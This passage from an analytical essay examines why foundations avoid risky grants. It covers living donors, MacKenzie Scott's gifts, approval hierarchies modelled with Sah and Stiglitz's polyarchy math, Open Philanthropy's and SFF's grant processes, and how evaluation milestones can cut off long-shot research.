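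Some answers suggested more willingness to take risks. When asked how much of a $10 million budget they would put into drug research at different odds of success, the staff gave a project with a 5% chance about a third more than the general trend predicted. People who would reject a long shot in a yes-or-no decision may be willing to give it a small share of the budget. The Ettingers' shorter article in Stanford Social Innovation Review (2015) suggests presenting grants to staff as a portfolio, with explicit permission to include some risky ones.

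The survey covered one foundation and asked about hypothetical grants, and many of its results about grantmaking were not statistically significant. Program staff answered much like their colleagues in finance and investment, so there is no sign here that grantmaking attracts unusually timid people. Staff were only moderately cautious when answering anonymously about grants whose failure could not hurt their careers. If foundations are much more cautious than this, the reason is more likely to be what staff expect to happen to them after a failure.

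### When the donor decides

A living donor, meaning a person who gave the money and still has a say in how it is spent, can't be fired or denied a promotion over a failed grant. The donor's gain from a success, s, may also grow with the size of the success, unlike an officer's credit, because the donor gave the money to do good. The donor's loss from a failure, f, is probably smaller than an officer's but not zero, since a failure can still disappoint or embarrass the donor.

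A donor who controls the board, or who gives without a foundation, also has the authority to make a grant without convincing anyone else, while an officer has to convince a president who answers to a board. The donor can act on long acquaintance with a scientist or on an argument that most people find strange. Katharine McCormick could pay for research on the contraceptive pill out of her own fortune, and the first donors to AI safety work had a similar freedom. A donor can also overrule cautious staff, or tell a nervous officer in advance that the donor will take the blame.

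Having a living donor is not enough to make risky grants possible if officers must persuade that donor one grant at a time. Karnofsky points out that people giving away large fortunes often know little about the fields they fund and do not work on philanthropy full time. If such a donor insists on approving every project, officers will mostly propose ones that are easy for a non-specialist to understand.

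Most large foundations operate without their original donors. The Center for Effective Philanthropy's 2015 survey, *Benchmarking Foundation Governance*, covered 64 private foundations that each give at least $10 million a year. The original donor sat on 22% of the boards, or about 14, and always had a vote. The donor's relatives sat on 50%, and the average board had ten members, as ThinkAdvisor reports. A donor may therefore have only one vote in ten, though the other members may well defer to the person who gave the money.

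Donors are probably more common on the boards of smaller foundations, but the available figures count relatives. According to the *Foundation Management Series*, relatives held about two-thirds of board seats at family foundations in 2009. At independent foundations they held 6.8%, and about 32% of those foundations had any member of the donor's family on the board. Relatives are not a substitute for the donor, however. NCFP's *Expanding Your Comfort Zone* (2016), a guide for family foundations, notes that their attitudes to risk vary with their professions, experiences and branch of the family. A grandson who did not make the money may also feel less free to risk it.

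No study seems to have compared the grants of foundations with living donors to those of foundations without them, although Ettinger and Ettinger suggested doing so. The nearest substitute is the Nonprofit Quarterly study of 33 foundations, in which those founded by successful entrepreneurs were especially willing to back risky projects. They managed the risk by reading reports thoroughly, visiting often and sometimes joining the grantee's board.

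However, most of those 33 foundations were small or middle-sized. A foundation whose founder is alive is usually younger than one whose founder died decades ago, and it may have fewer staff and layers of approval. A simple comparison could not show which of these differences mattered. A study that followed the same foundations from before their donors died until some years afterwards would be more informative.

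### MacKenzie Scott's gifts

MacKenzie Scott is the best-known living donor who gives without the usual procedures. She received about 4% of Amazon in her 2019 divorce from its founder, Jeff Bezos. Since then she has given away more than $26 billion in over 2,700 gifts, and she is still worth more than $27 billion (Lin, 2026, *After $26 billion in gifts, MacKenzie Scott is still worth $27 billion*). In 2025 she gave $7 billion (Lake, 2026, *MacKenzie Scott alone accounted for one-third of America's $19.2 billion in megagifts*).

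Smith Arrillaga, Buteau and colleagues (2025) surveyed 813 of MacKenzie Scott's recipients for *Breaking the Mold*, the final report of a three-year study by the Center for Effective Philanthropy of what happened to them. The median gift was $5 million, about forty times the median grant in the center's data on larger foundations with staff. It equalled 77% of the recipient's budget for the previous year. Recipients could spend it on anything, at any time, with little or no reporting. A program officer who proposed such a grant to an ordinary board would take a considerable personal risk.

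Scott is much less adventurous in choosing recipients. Her team researches candidates privately and looks for stable finances, several years of results, evidence of outcomes and experienced leaders. The median recipient in the survey had a budget of $7 million, while most American nonprofits have budgets of $500,000 or less. Her largest gifts include $436 million to Habitat for Humanity, which builds houses, and $281 million to Boys & Girls Clubs of America. She has also given $461 million to 16 public education institutions in California (Lake, 2026, *MacKenzie Scott gave California public education $461 million*).

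One smaller recipient, the scholarship charity Achieve Atlanta, got a second $8 million in November 2026. It has the kind of record an outsider can check quickly. Lin reports an independent evaluation in which 42% of the charity's students had graduated from college six years after high school, compared with 36% of similar students.

Scott's giving therefore shows great trust in organisations but little appetite for unproven ideas. She accepts the risk that a grantee will mismanage the money, and she accepted controversy by giving $275 million to Planned Parenthood, which provides abortions. But a scholarship fund with a good record will probably achieve something. Three researchers with a strange theory and no financial accounts would fail most of her tests, though a hits-based funder might want to back them. The center's study, however, leaves out the gifts Scott made through an open call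 for community organisations.

Some recipients took risks of their own. About half said the gift had let them try things they would not have considered before, mostly new programmes. Many were also careful with the money, and those who received it in 2020 had spent a median of 60% by mid-2024. These findings rely on what grateful recipients said about themselves, and 57% of those invited did not answer. The center has received $10 million from Scott, though other donors paid for the study.

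Few foundations have copied her. Smith Arrillaga and colleagues also surveyed 243 foundation leaders, nearly all chief executives. Although 93% saw a benefit in letting recipients decide how to use the money, only 7% said her approach had some or a lot of influence on their own. Many worried that recipients would struggle once the money ran out, and 46% criticized the secrecy of her selection process.

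Yet 52% thought their own foundation should make more large, unrestricted grants lasting several years. Unrestricted grants are not necessarily risky, but this is direct evidence that a foundation can be more restrictive than its chief executive would like. Some of the reasons were practical. Among those who wanted to do more, about a quarter said the foundation was too small, and about a quarter feared committing money for future years, which Scott can do without asking anyone.

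### Timid, fickle and flattered donors

Living donors can also be cautious. They have reputations to protect, and many have spent decades learning to avoid losses. They also differ enormously in how fast they give, even when their money comes from the same company. Bezos's gifts of Amazon shares in 2026 came to $629 million, under 0.3% of what he holds, according to *Jeff Bezos gave away $629 million in Amazon stock in 2026* (John, 2026). About a quarter of his $10 billion pledge to the Bezos Earth Fund has been spent, with four years to go. Slow giving is not the same as cautious giving, but the contrast with Scott shows that we can predict little about how donors will give from the fact that they are alive.

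A donor who can approve a strange project without anyone's agreement can also abandon it that way. The Hewlett Foundation tells grantees that its written strategies protect them from capricious changes when a program officer leaves. Grantees have no comparable protection when a donor has a change of heart, and some had to find other money when Good Ventures withdrew from certain fields. Long shots are especially vulnerable because they need years of support. If a donor has a 10% chance of losing interest each year, a ten-year project has only a 35% chance of keeping its funding to the end. A foundation that decides slowly and by committee might support such a project more reliably, but the committee might never approve it.

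Grantees want the donor's money and staff owe the donor their jobs, so both have reason to flatter the donor, and flattery is hard to detect. An officer may come to fear the donor's displeasure instead of failure, and will then take risks only where the donor already favors them. Karnofsky looked for officers who would decide as he and Tuna would if they had more time and expertise. That is a sensible way to delegate, but it could also select people who agree with them. He says they often learned about a field by questioning the parts of a proposal that seemed wrong to them, which works only if officers are willing to argue.

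Donors can also be mistaken even when nobody flatters them. Someone who got rich through one unlikely success may trust hunches too much and estimate a 10% chance of success when the real chance is 2%. Having to persuade a president and a board discourages program officers from proposing long shots, but it also gives someone a chance to question such estimates.

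## Boards, layers of approval and small staffs

At a large foundation, a proposal may need approval from a program officer, a director, the president and the board. Their review is partly meant to stop bad grants, but each of them will also reject some good ones by mistake. The more people who have to approve a proposal, the more good projects the foundation loses, especially unusual ones.

*Human Fallibility and Economic Organization* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1985) compares two ways of arranging reviewers who make mistakes. In a hierarchy, a project needs approval at every level. In a polyarchy, any reviewer can approve a project, and a project that one reviewer rejects goes to another. Suppose each reviewer independently approves a given project with probability p. A two-person hierarchy approves it with probability p², and a two-person polyarchy with probability p + (1 − p)p. The polyarchy therefore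 approves more good projects and more bad ones.

Suppose there are four reviewers. Each accepts 90% of good conventional projects, because their merits are easy to see, but 50% of good unusual projects and 20% of bad projects of either kind. "Good" here means worth funding on the evidence available beforehand, so a vaccine project with a 10% chance of success can be good even though it will probably fail.

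| Approvals needed | Good conventional project | Good unusual project | Bad project |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 66% | 6% | 0.2% |
| Any three | 95% | 31% | 3% |
| Any two | 99.6% | 69% | 18% |
| Any one | nearly 100% | 94% | 59% |

If all four reviewers must agree, 66% of the conventional projects are approved (0.9⁴), but only 6% of the unusual ones (0.5⁴). An unusual project is less than a tenth as likely as a conventional one to get past all four reviewers, though it is more than half as likely to get past a single reviewer. If approval from any one reviewer is enough, 94% of the good unusual projects are approved, but so are 59% of the bad ones.

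The best rule depends on how common good projects are and how much they are worth. Sah and Stiglitz reduce the choice between their two systems to a question about split decisions. If two reviewers disagree about a project, is it worth funding on average? If so, one approval should be enough. In symbols, the polyarchy does better when

α × x₁ × p₁(1 − p₁) > (1 − α) × x₂ × p₂(1 − p₂),

where α is the share of projects that are good, x₁ is the gain from a good project, x₂ is the loss from a bad one, and p₁ and p₂ are the chances that a reviewer accepts each.

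Suppose four reviewers receive 100 unusual proposals, ten of them good. Letting any one reviewer approve a grant, instead of requiring all four, would fund about nine more good projects and 53 more bad ones. That is worthwhile only if a good project gains at least six times as much as a bad one loses. Even then, a funder looking for hits may do better to require two approvals. In this example, two is the best requirement when a good project gains between about 4 and 15 times what a bad one loses, and a single approval is best only above 15.

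Sah and Stiglitz judged in an earlier paper, *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1984), that the conditions favouring polyarchy were the more plausible ones. But they were mainly comparing market economies with centrally run ones. A company that keeps choosing bad projects eventually goes bankrupt, whereas a foundation that does so can keep operating.

The figures in the table also assume that reviewers make their mistakes independently. Four people with similar backgrounds who read the same memo will make many of the same mistakes. If they always agreed, four approvals would let through as many projects as one. Most foundations are probably somewhere in between, so extra layers do less damage, and give less protection, than the table suggests.

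Layers of approval also affect which projects program officers propose. An officer who needs three more approvals has a 73% chance of getting them for a good conventional project and a 12.5% chance for a good unusual one. If each proposal takes a month to prepare, conventional projects produce nearly six times as many grants for the same work, and officers who notice this will stop preparing unusual ones. A board that approves everything it sees may therefore be as restrictive as one that often rejects proposals. The Hewlett Foundation's practice of anticipating its trustees' objections suggests as much.

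Some venture capitalists have adopted a rule close to the last row of the table. *Investment Committee Voting and the Financing of Innovation* (Malenko, Nanda and colleagues, 2020) found that at a substantial share of prominent firms, one enthusiastic partner can commit the firm to an early-stage company even if the others like it less. The same firms require a majority or unanimity for later-stage investments. In a later version of the study, *Catching outliers*, partners say they use the early-stage rule to catch outliers. The researchers' explanation is that the best projects may be outstanding in some respects and flawed in others, so a partner who examines only the flawed part will vote no.

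A foundation could copy this practice by letting one officer approve a small first grant and requiring wider agreement for a large renewal. But unlike a venture capital partner, a program officer has no share in profits to encourage a careful choice.

### What chief executives want from their boards

The average board of a large private foundation had ten members in the 2015 survey mentioned earlier. If ten trustees judged projects as the reviewers above did and decided by majority vote, they would approve 99.8% of good conventional projects, 38% of good unusual ones and 0.6% of bad ones. If they approved a project only when nobody objected, they would fund 35% of the good conventional projects and about 0.1% of the good unusual ones.

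The Center for Effective Philanthropy asked foundation leaders about their boards in the autumn of 2025. Its report, *Foundation Governance Today* (2026), draws on 227 survey responses (a 30% response rate) from American foundations that give at least $5 million a year, and on 31 interviews. Twenty percent of the chief executives surveyed, or about 45, thought their board's tolerance for risk needed to change. They most often wanted their boards to take more risks, spend more and understand what was happening to grantees.

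These executives were answering questions about the federal government's actions in 2025, including budget cuts that hurt many nonprofits. When they discussed risk, some meant lawsuits and government intervention, so the 20% figure is weak evidence of how many boards reject projects because they might fail. Most of the executives interviewed (84%) were broadly happy with their boards, but some might be happy because they have learned to propose only what their trustees will accept.

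One interviewee described a board that avoided discussing whether to spend more because everyone knew that "one or two people" had very conservative views. The other members' reluctance to start an argument gave those people much the same power as a formal veto.

In the interviews, about a third (32%) of the executives attributed their board's support to the trustees' commitment to the foundation's mission, and about a quarter (26%) to the trustees' trust in the staff. One said that because of this trust, the staff did not have to work out every detail before asking for money. A board that trusts its staff still has to approve grants, but it does so more readily. If trust raised a board's chance of accepting a good unusual project from 50% to 90%, the board would approve nearly twice as many of them, though it would probably accept more bad projects too. However, the executives were mostly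 praising their boards for acting quickly in an emergency, and a board that quickly approves aid to familiar grantees might still be wary of an unusual idea.

### Delegating by project, person or process

A funder can also avoid layers of approval by delegating more of the decision. Karnofsky distinguishes three ways to delegate, using research into new malaria treatments as his example.

A funder who delegates by project asks a program officer to find promising research, then decides personally whether to pay for it. This arrangement tempts officers to propose whatever is easiest to justify.

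Delegating by person means choosing an officer to trust and then funding what the officer recommends, such as malaria research, without mastering the details. Karnofsky thinks this gives the best results when it works. But he knows of no quick and reliable way to judge people, and finds that it usually takes a long time working with them. An officer with so much freedom may also favour friends. A funder who simply looks for impressive people will tend to find those who are already successful, and they will often lead it to fields that are already popular.

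Under delegation by process, the funder invites proposals, asks a panel of experts to score them on fixed criteria and combines the scores by a set method. Many grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, work this way. The funder can use expert knowledge without depending on one person's honesty or taste. But applicants learn to write for the criteria, decisions are slow, and the process may not accommodate a project its designers did not foresee. Karnofsky considers this approach excellent for funders that must avoid looking unfair, as many governments must.

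Averaging reviewers' scores particularly disadvantages projects that divide opinion. If four reviewers score a project 10, 3, 3 and 3 out of 10, its average is 4.75. A project that gets 6 from everyone will beat it, though nobody is excited about it. Karnofsky concluded that hits-based giving should rely mostly on people, with enough questions about individual projects to check that the funder has chosen the right people.

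### How the 50/40/10 rule worked

Open Philanthropy's grant process shows how a funder can examine a project closely without giving many people a veto. *Our Grantmaking So Far*, which Toner wrote while managing that process, describes the steps. An investigator, usually the program officer, first gathered basic facts about a possible grant, such as its cost, timetable, other funding and risks, and then asked for permission to express "strong interest" to the applicant. This early check kept applicants from spending weeks on a proposal that senior staff would never support.

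Next the investigator settled the details with the applicant and took any concerns back to senior staff, who had to approve the final recommendation. Sometimes another colleague questioned the case intensively, but the grant didn't need that colleague's approval. In Sah and Stiglitz's terms, this gives the funder another person's knowledge without adding another layer of approval.

In *The world's most intellectual foundation is hiring* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018), Karnofsky said that Open Philanthropy, which then gave away $100 million to $200 million a year, tried to minimize the number of people who could block a grant. Officers had to write numerical predictions about each grant and the best case against it, and Karnofsky and Cari Tuna then reviewed the write-up. Toner contrasts this close, frequent contact between officers and the people who approve grants with the practice at foundations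 where a board or benefactor reviews proposals at periodic meetings, which can make decisions slow and unpredictable.

Under the 50/40/10 rule described earlier, senior staff had to accept the case for at least half of an officer's grantmaking and be able to imagine accepting another 40%. If the rule counts dollars, an officer who recommends $10 million of grants in a year can make up to $1 million of discretionary grants without persuading senior staff of their merit. The rule doesn't require any discretionary grants, so an officer may also persuade senior staff of every grant.

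Discretionary grants went through a much shorter approval process, but staff still checked them for risks to Open Philanthropy. An officer could therefore fund a project that would probably achieve nothing, but not one that might embarrass the organisation or break the law.

If the officer, Karnofsky and Tuna each had a 50% chance of recognising a good unusual project, and all three had to be convinced, 12.5% of such projects would survive. If Karnofsky and Tuna only had to be able to imagine being convinced, and each could do so 80% of the time, 32% would survive. With discretionary grants, 50% would survive, because only the officer's judgment of a project's merit counts. But the rule limits these grants to a tenth of the officer's grantmaking, and the officer may prefer to save that allowance for a favourite project.

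Such a rule also depends on senior staff keeping their promise. Sah and Stiglitz argue that being able to decentralise doesn't guarantee that a hierarchy will do at least as well as a polyarchy. People with the right to intervene also have a duty to do so when something looks wrong, and must gather the information to judge when that is. The two systems are equivalent only if those people firmly commit not to intervene. If a discretionary grant failed badly, senior staff would be tempted to look harder at the next one, and the officer would soon have to persuade them again.

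### When one enthusiast is enough

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) applies the same idea to almost all of its grants. It organises grant rounds for donors, chiefly Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Many of its grants go to groups that work on AI safety. For each round, it invites a temporary group of evaluators, called recommenders, to take part in its "S-process", short for "simulation process".

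Each recommender estimates how much good an extra dollar would do at each applicant, and how that value falls as the applicant receives more. The recommenders do not vote on which projects to fund. An algorithm has them take turns allocating money, each to the applicant where that recommender thinks the next dollar would do the most good. They discuss their disagreements and revise their estimates. The donor similarly estimates the value of following each recommender, so a persuasive recommender can end up allocating more. The donor can also adjust the final amounts.

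The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) states that its process generally favours projects that at least one recommender is excited to fund over those that every recommender is excited to fund. A project that one recommender strongly supports can therefore get money even if the others would give it nothing.

The 2025 results look consistent with this. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025), twelve recommenders in three tracks recommended $34.33 million for Tallinn to give. Of the 88 grants listed, about 30 drew all their money from a single track. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an early AI safety organisation, was to receive $1,607,000, of which $1,561,000 was recommended by the three recommenders on the Freedom Track, which looks for ways to prevent concentrations of power. The company Ovelle Bio was to receive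 $667,000, although its entry carries two asterisks, the fund's mark for recommenders who publicly disendorse a grant, so a committee that needed unanimity would have turned it down.

The same round included an artificial recommender that averaged everyone's estimates. It allocated nothing to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and $676,000 to FAR AI, a research organisation to which the three tracks together allocated only $243,000. This is roughly what we would expect if averaging favours applicants whom many people like moderately. But the amounts reflect opinions imperfectly, because a recommender may give nothing to a favourite applicant that others have already funded.

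The donor in this system keeps full control. In 2023 Tallinn gave $1 million to a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for which the S-process had recommended $223,000. *Considerations against s-process philanthropy* contrasts this arrangement with the usual one, in which a donor gives a foundation money and broad directions and leaves the details to the foundation. In the S-process, recommenders must compete for the donor's confidence each time. This prevents a permanent staff from becoming the only route to the money, but it could reward recommenders for being persuasive.

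One of the recommenders in the 2026 round criticised the process in *SFF is very suboptimal*. The fund had told recommenders to expect 30 hours of work, but the required tasks took much longer. The author read no application in full and said that recommenders often relied on AI-generated summaries. Most were new to the role and got little training, and nobody was responsible for following an applicant from one year to the next. Decisions came five months after the deadline. The author still guessed that the grants were worth more than half of what a better system could achieve with the same budget. Another recommender from that round endorsed the criticism.

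An SFF representative replied that recommenders had to skim about 200 proposals but form opinions on only 50, and could divide up the detailed work. Even so, 50 proposals in 30 hours is 36 minutes each, if none of the 30 hours goes to skimming or meetings. An enthusiast may recognise a strange but promising project in 36 minutes, but finding out why it will not work could easily take longer.

### Giving the budget to outsiders

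In regranting, a funder gives a budget to outside individuals, who choose grants without even a joint discussion. The FTX Future Fund did this in 2022, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) has a version called Speculation Grants. Tallinn or one of the fund's advisers chooses trusted people, known as speculators, and any one of them can approve a request. SFF says most successful applicants get the money within a month. Speculators approved more than $8 million in April and May 2026, while the recommenders' decisions were still months away.

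Regranting is fast, and it lets a funder use the knowledge of people who would never take a foundation job. A regrantor who knows a young researcher's work can support it without explaining it to anyone. But there may be no colleague to point out that the project could do harm or that the applicant is the regrantor's friend. Small budgets limit the money lost on a wasted grant, but they protect less well against harm, since a cheap project can still damage its own cause.

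A regrantor's independence also depends on how the funder refills the budget. SFF refills speculators' budgets in later grant rounds. If the amount depends on what the recommenders think of the grants, speculators have a reason to predict the recommenders' tastes instead of following their own. The two groups sometimes disagreed in 2025. For example, the Center for AI Safety received $433,911 in Speculation Grants, but recommenders later thought $289,000 was the right amount.

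SFF also uses Speculation Grants as an entrance test. Only applicants who have received one are guaranteed consideration in the main round, although a recommender can add others. A project therefore usually needs two supporters, one speculator and one recommender. Sah and Stiglitz show why this arrangement can be useful. If eight of the reviewers in the earlier example could each approve a project alone, 99.6% of good unusual projects would be approved, but so would 83% of bad ones. If the same eight were split into two groups of four, and a project needed one approval from each group, those figures would fall to 88% and 35%.

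### Why a small staff may prefer large grants

People who want foundations to take more risks often recommend a small staff, since there are fewer people to say no. SFF moves a lot of money with few evaluators. In 2025 its recommendations came to about $2.9 million per recommender, compared with about $1.5 million in 2023, when six people recommended $9.16 million. The fund planned to distribute $10 million to $20 million through its main track in 2026, on the advice of six recommenders. If they had kept to 30 hours each, they would have directed between $56,000 and $111,000 per hour of work.

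These ratios make the fund look leaner than it is. They leave out the speculators, the administrators and the people who build the software, and recommenders work on a round for only part of the year. A large foundation's payroll includes such supporting staff, as well as people who evaluate past grants or manage the endowment. A fair comparison would count only the time people at each funder spend choosing grants, and would separate those who investigate a project from those who can block it.

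Having few staff also pushes foundations toward familiar grantees. Suppose one program officer has 40 weeks a year for investigations and $20 million to give away. An unfamiliar group takes four weeks to investigate and can use $300,000, while a familiar organisation takes one week and can use $2 million. The officer could give away the whole budget in ten weeks by funding ten familiar organisations. Investigating only unfamiliar groups would take all year and use only $3 million. If the officer must spend the full budget, they can fund at most about seven unfamiliar groups, which would get roughly a tenth of the money.

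If two officers shared the same budget, new groups could get about 27% of it. But this works only if each officer can approve grants alone. If the second officer's job is to review the first one's recommendations, the foundation has added another layer of approval and hardly any time for finding new projects. Adding staff may therefore make a foundation more or less cautious, depending on which of these jobs the new people do.

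A funder can also save time by trusting people more. Toner notes that investigations use scarce staff capacity, and that Open Philanthropy needed to investigate less when it trusted the investigator more. Trusting the grantee also reduces the need to investigate, which helps an adventurous scientist whom the officer has known for years, but not an equally good one whom nobody at the foundation has met. MacKenzie Scott's gifts fit this pattern, as most are very large and go to organisations with established records.

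SFF's 2025 grants only partly fit the idea that a small group of evaluators must ignore small projects and favour established organisations. Of the 88 grants, 18 were for less than $100,000, and the smallest was for $15,950. But eight organisations were to get more than $1 million each, together about a third of the money. Four of the eight had also been on the fund's 2023 list, and a fifth was a centre at RAND, one of the best-known American think tanks. The largest grant, $2,035,000, went to the AI Futures Project, which was not on the 2023 list.

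Grantees in the Nonprofit Quarterly study found foundations less willing to experiment if they had more than about $500 million. If layers of approval are the reason, such a foundation could become bolder without shrinking. It could employ many program officers and let each make small grants alone, while keeping its other approvals for large grants and for projects that could do serious harm.

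## Evaluation and the admission of failure

A project usually has to win approval again when its grant runs out. The foundation decides partly on the basis of evaluation, which is everything it does to find out whether its grants are working. The program officer and the grantee first agree on goals and on indicators, the things they will count or observe along the way, such as pupils taught or papers published. The grantee then sends reports, and the officer compares them with the goals and recommends renewing or ending the grant.

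*The State of Foundation Performance Assessment* (Buteau and Buchanan, 2011) surveyed 173 chief executives of foundations that give at least $5 million a year. Almost all of these foundations relied on anecdotal feedback, grantees' written reports and site visits. More than 90% also carried out formal evaluations, but most formally evaluated half or fewer of their grants, and the median foundation spent only 2% of its grant budget on these evaluations. An officer deciding whether to renew an ordinary grant may therefore have little to go on except the grantee's reports and their own observations.

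The Robin Hood Foundation, which fights poverty in New York, has used an unusually explicit rule for ending grants, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Philanthropy's Preoccupation With Airing Failures Is a Mixed Blessing* (2017). Before making a grant, it estimated how much the project would reduce poverty. If the project fell short after one year, the foundation gave it another year to improve, along with advice and sometimes extra money. If the project still had not reduced poverty enough to justify its cost by the third year, the foundation stopped funding it. Three years is long enough for a job-training programme to show results, but not for most basic research.

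### How a long shot fails its evaluation

Suppose a foundation gives $1 million a year to each of two projects meant to help people with a disabling illness return to work. One is a training programme that gets 300 people into jobs every year. The other is ten years of basic research with a 10% chance of producing a treatment that would let 100,000 people return to work. On average the research will help 10,000 people, more than three times as many as the training will over the same ten years.

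| Stage | Training programme | Basic research |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | 300 more people in work each year | A treatment within ten years |
| Indicator | Number of people in work | Finding the cause of the illness by year three |
| Report after three years | 900 people in work | Cause not found |
| Renewal decision | Renew | End the grant |
| Average result if funded for ten years | 3,000 people in work | 10,000 people in work |

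The research loses its funding at the renewal decision, but the problem begins when the officer chooses the indicator. There is no treatment to count in the third year, so the officer picks a milestone, which is a guess about how the discovery will happen. Suppose the guess is poor, and only 30% of the projects that will eventually succeed reach the milestone on time, compared with 20% of those that will fail. If 10% of projects eventually succeed, 79% of all projects will miss the milestone, including 70% of the future successes.

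Missing this milestone should hardly change the foundation's mind, because the chance of success falls only from 10% to 8.9%. The remaining seven years of research would help about 1,270 people per million dollars on average, compared with 300 for the training programme. But a foundation that judges both projects by their third-year indicators will keep the training and drop the research. If it does this every time and moves the money it saves into training, each $10 million will help about 4,700 people on average instead of 10,000.

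The same rule does some good with a better milestone. If 90% of future successes reach the milestone, but still only 20% of failures, a project that misses it has only a 1.4% chance of success, and the rest of its budget would do more good if spent on training. If the foundation stops such projects and moves the money to training, each $10 million helps about 10,500 people on average, slightly more than if it funded every research project to the end. Whether evaluation hurts long shots therefore depends on how well early indicators predict the final result, and nobody may know how well they do so for an untried idea.

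An officer can avoid the problem by promising only what the researchers are sure to deliver, such as four papers and a conference. The foundation will probably renew the grant, but it won't have learned whether the research is any good. The officer can also avoid the problem by proposing the training programme instead of the research.

### Strategic philanthropy and its critics

Foundations came to rely on goals and indicators largely through strategic philanthropy, in which a foundation analyses a social problem, plans how to solve it and tracks the results. The plan usually includes a theory of change, an account of the steps by which the grants should bring about the result. Foundations have long cared about results. Buteau and Buchanan cite the critic William Schambra, who traces the "mania to measure" back to the first very large American foundations. But strategic philanthropy spread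 after the Gates Foundation began to emphasise data and more consultants offered to help. In *Beyond the Veneer of Strategic Philanthropy*, Patrizi and Heid Thompson (2010) see the emphasis on planning partly as a reaction to a period when some foundations hardly considered whether their grants were likely to work.

In theory, strategic philanthropy leaves room for risky grants. Paul Brest, a former president of the Hewlett Foundation, is one of its leading advocates, and Phil Buchanan of the Center for Effective Philanthropy praises him in Stanford Social Innovation Review for urging foundations to back even efforts with a low probability of success when the potential reward is large enough. But in Buteau and Buchanan's survey, 57% of chief executives agreed that there is an inherent tension between assessing performance and being free to take risks on innovative ideas, and 25% disagreed.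 Still, only 19% thought that foundation staff should rely less on data and more on intuition, so apparently many of those who saw a tension thought the data was worth it.

Patrizi and Heid Thompson advise foundations on strategy and evaluation, and in 2008 they brought together senior staff from 28 foundations to discuss the subject. They argue that most foundations have adopted the documents of strategic philanthropy without changing how they work. Companies usually base their performance measures on statistics about a process they already understand. A foundation that starts something new has no such statistics, so its measures may rest on "nothing more than mere speculation", like the poor milestone in the example above. The political scientist Kenneth Prewitt, commenting on strategic philanthropy, thinks foundation officers need not be embarrassed that they can't foresee everything,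 but should be embarrassed if fixed targets prevent sensible adjustments.

Patrizi and Heid Thompson also found that officers under pressure to make the next grant have little time to learn from the last one, and that many grantee reports go unread. One foundation discovered that 55% of its grants fell outside its own strategies, so those strategies can hardly be what kept its officers from making unusual grants. Patrizi and Heid Thompson want foundations to keep evaluating, but to put less effort into the plan and more into finding out what happens afterwards.

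In *Free To Fail?* (2017), Kevin Jennings, who then ran the Arcus Foundation, blames the attitude of foundation leaders more than their methods. He argues that a theory of change is a hypothesis, but that too many of his colleagues treat it as a promise of results. When the hypothesis turns out to be wrong, they take this as proof that somebody thought badly or did poor work. This would explain how a foundation could plan and measure sensibly and still become timid.

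Some of the people who promoted strategic philanthropy later had regrets. Hal Harvey, who wrote the handbook *Money Well Spent* with Brest, published his regrets in 2016. Nonprofit Quarterly's *The Strategic Philanthropy Crowd*, a hostile commentary, quotes him as warning grantmakers not to confuse strategy with omniscience or "suffocating process", because doing so would kill what they were trying to create. The commentary complains that Harvey blamed other people for taking a good idea too far. He did not give up the idea, and in *Grants Can Create Dysfunction at Charities*, he and Brest still call a strong strategy essential. They worry instead about confusion over whether the funder's strategy or the grantee's should come first.

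Mark Kramer, who founded FSG, a consulting firm that helped spread strategic philanthropy, changed his mind more thoroughly. He once found it hard to imagine how anyone with a goal could object to clear objectives, evidence and monitoring. In 2024 he and Steve Phillips, a donor and political writer, argued in Stanford Social Innovation Review that strategic philanthropy had been "astonishingly ineffective". Americans gave $55 billion to charity in 1980 and $485 billion in 2022, while the poverty rate barely moved. Kramer and Phillips would rather give poor people cash and help them vote.

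The main complaints in their article are that rich donors presume to know what poor people need and that only governments can act on a national scale, though the article is sometimes read as a confession that measurement failed. They concede that conditions might have become worse without philanthropy. In *Friday Notes, May 31, 2024*, the former grantmaker Ruth Levine (2024) objected that they use "strategic philanthropy" too broadly for the term to be useful, and treat the survival of big social problems as proof that this kind of philanthropy failed. Jodi Nelson and Fay Twersky of the Arthur M. Blank Family Foundation replied in Stanford Social Innovation Review that strategy helps a foundation focus and learn, and that funders should measure to improve, not to prove something or cast blame.

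These critics make a good case that foundations plan too rigidly and listen too little to grantees. They offer much less evidence that measurement makes foundations turn down projects that might fail. Kramer and Phillips hardly address that question.

### Why bold funders need evaluation

A funder that excuses every failure as a bold bet will never discover that its bets are bad. Suppose two funders each believe their long shots have a 10% chance of success, but the true figure is 10% for the first and 2% for the second. Nobody can tell them apart after a single failed grant, because the first funder's grants fail 90% of the time and the second's 98%. After ten grants, the chance of having had no success is 35% for the first funder and 82% for the second. After fifty, the chances are 0.5% and 36%. A funder with fifty failures and no success should conclude that its estimates were much too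 high.

A funder can count its successes only if someone writes down what each grant is meant to achieve and later checks whether it did. Otherwise staff may remember failures as nobler than they were, or redefine a disappointing result as the one they wanted. Patrizi and Heid Thompson have doubts about metrics, but they still call it a serious problem that foundations can squander money so easily.

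Foundation leaders may also know less about their results than they think. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reports that in the Center for Effective Philanthropy's 2018 survey of 119 chief executives, almost two-thirds said they understood very or extremely well which of their programmes were working. The methods they found most useful were site visits, focus groups and anecdotes from grantees, but grantees who hope for another grant have a strong incentive to make site visits go well.

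In 1999 the James Irvine Foundation in California approved CORAL, an eight-year programme to help low-achieving children in five cities through after-school activities. It was the largest programme in the foundation's history. *Midcourse Corrections to a Major Initiative* (Walker 2007) describes how Irvine began with a test in Pasadena. Local groups took longer than expected to agree on anything, and some objected when the foundation helped the lead agency buy a former YMCA building without consulting them. Several board members were worried, but the staff were enthusiastic and treated each difficulty as a reason for more consultants and planning time. They went ahead with four more cities and promised each site $2 million a year for six years.

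In 2003 an outside evaluation gave the programme low ratings. By then Irvine had spent more than half the estimated budget, and new research had undercut some of the programme's assumptions. The content had varied greatly from city to city, and much of it was homework help, sports and arts. The foundation brought in Public/Private Ventures, a research organisation which Walker led at the time, to help redirect the work. Youth Today's *Is Reading Fundamental After School?* (2008) found that children at a San Jose school were spending 90 minutes a day on reading and writing. Results were promising, but the evaluators could say only that the programme might have helped children to read better.

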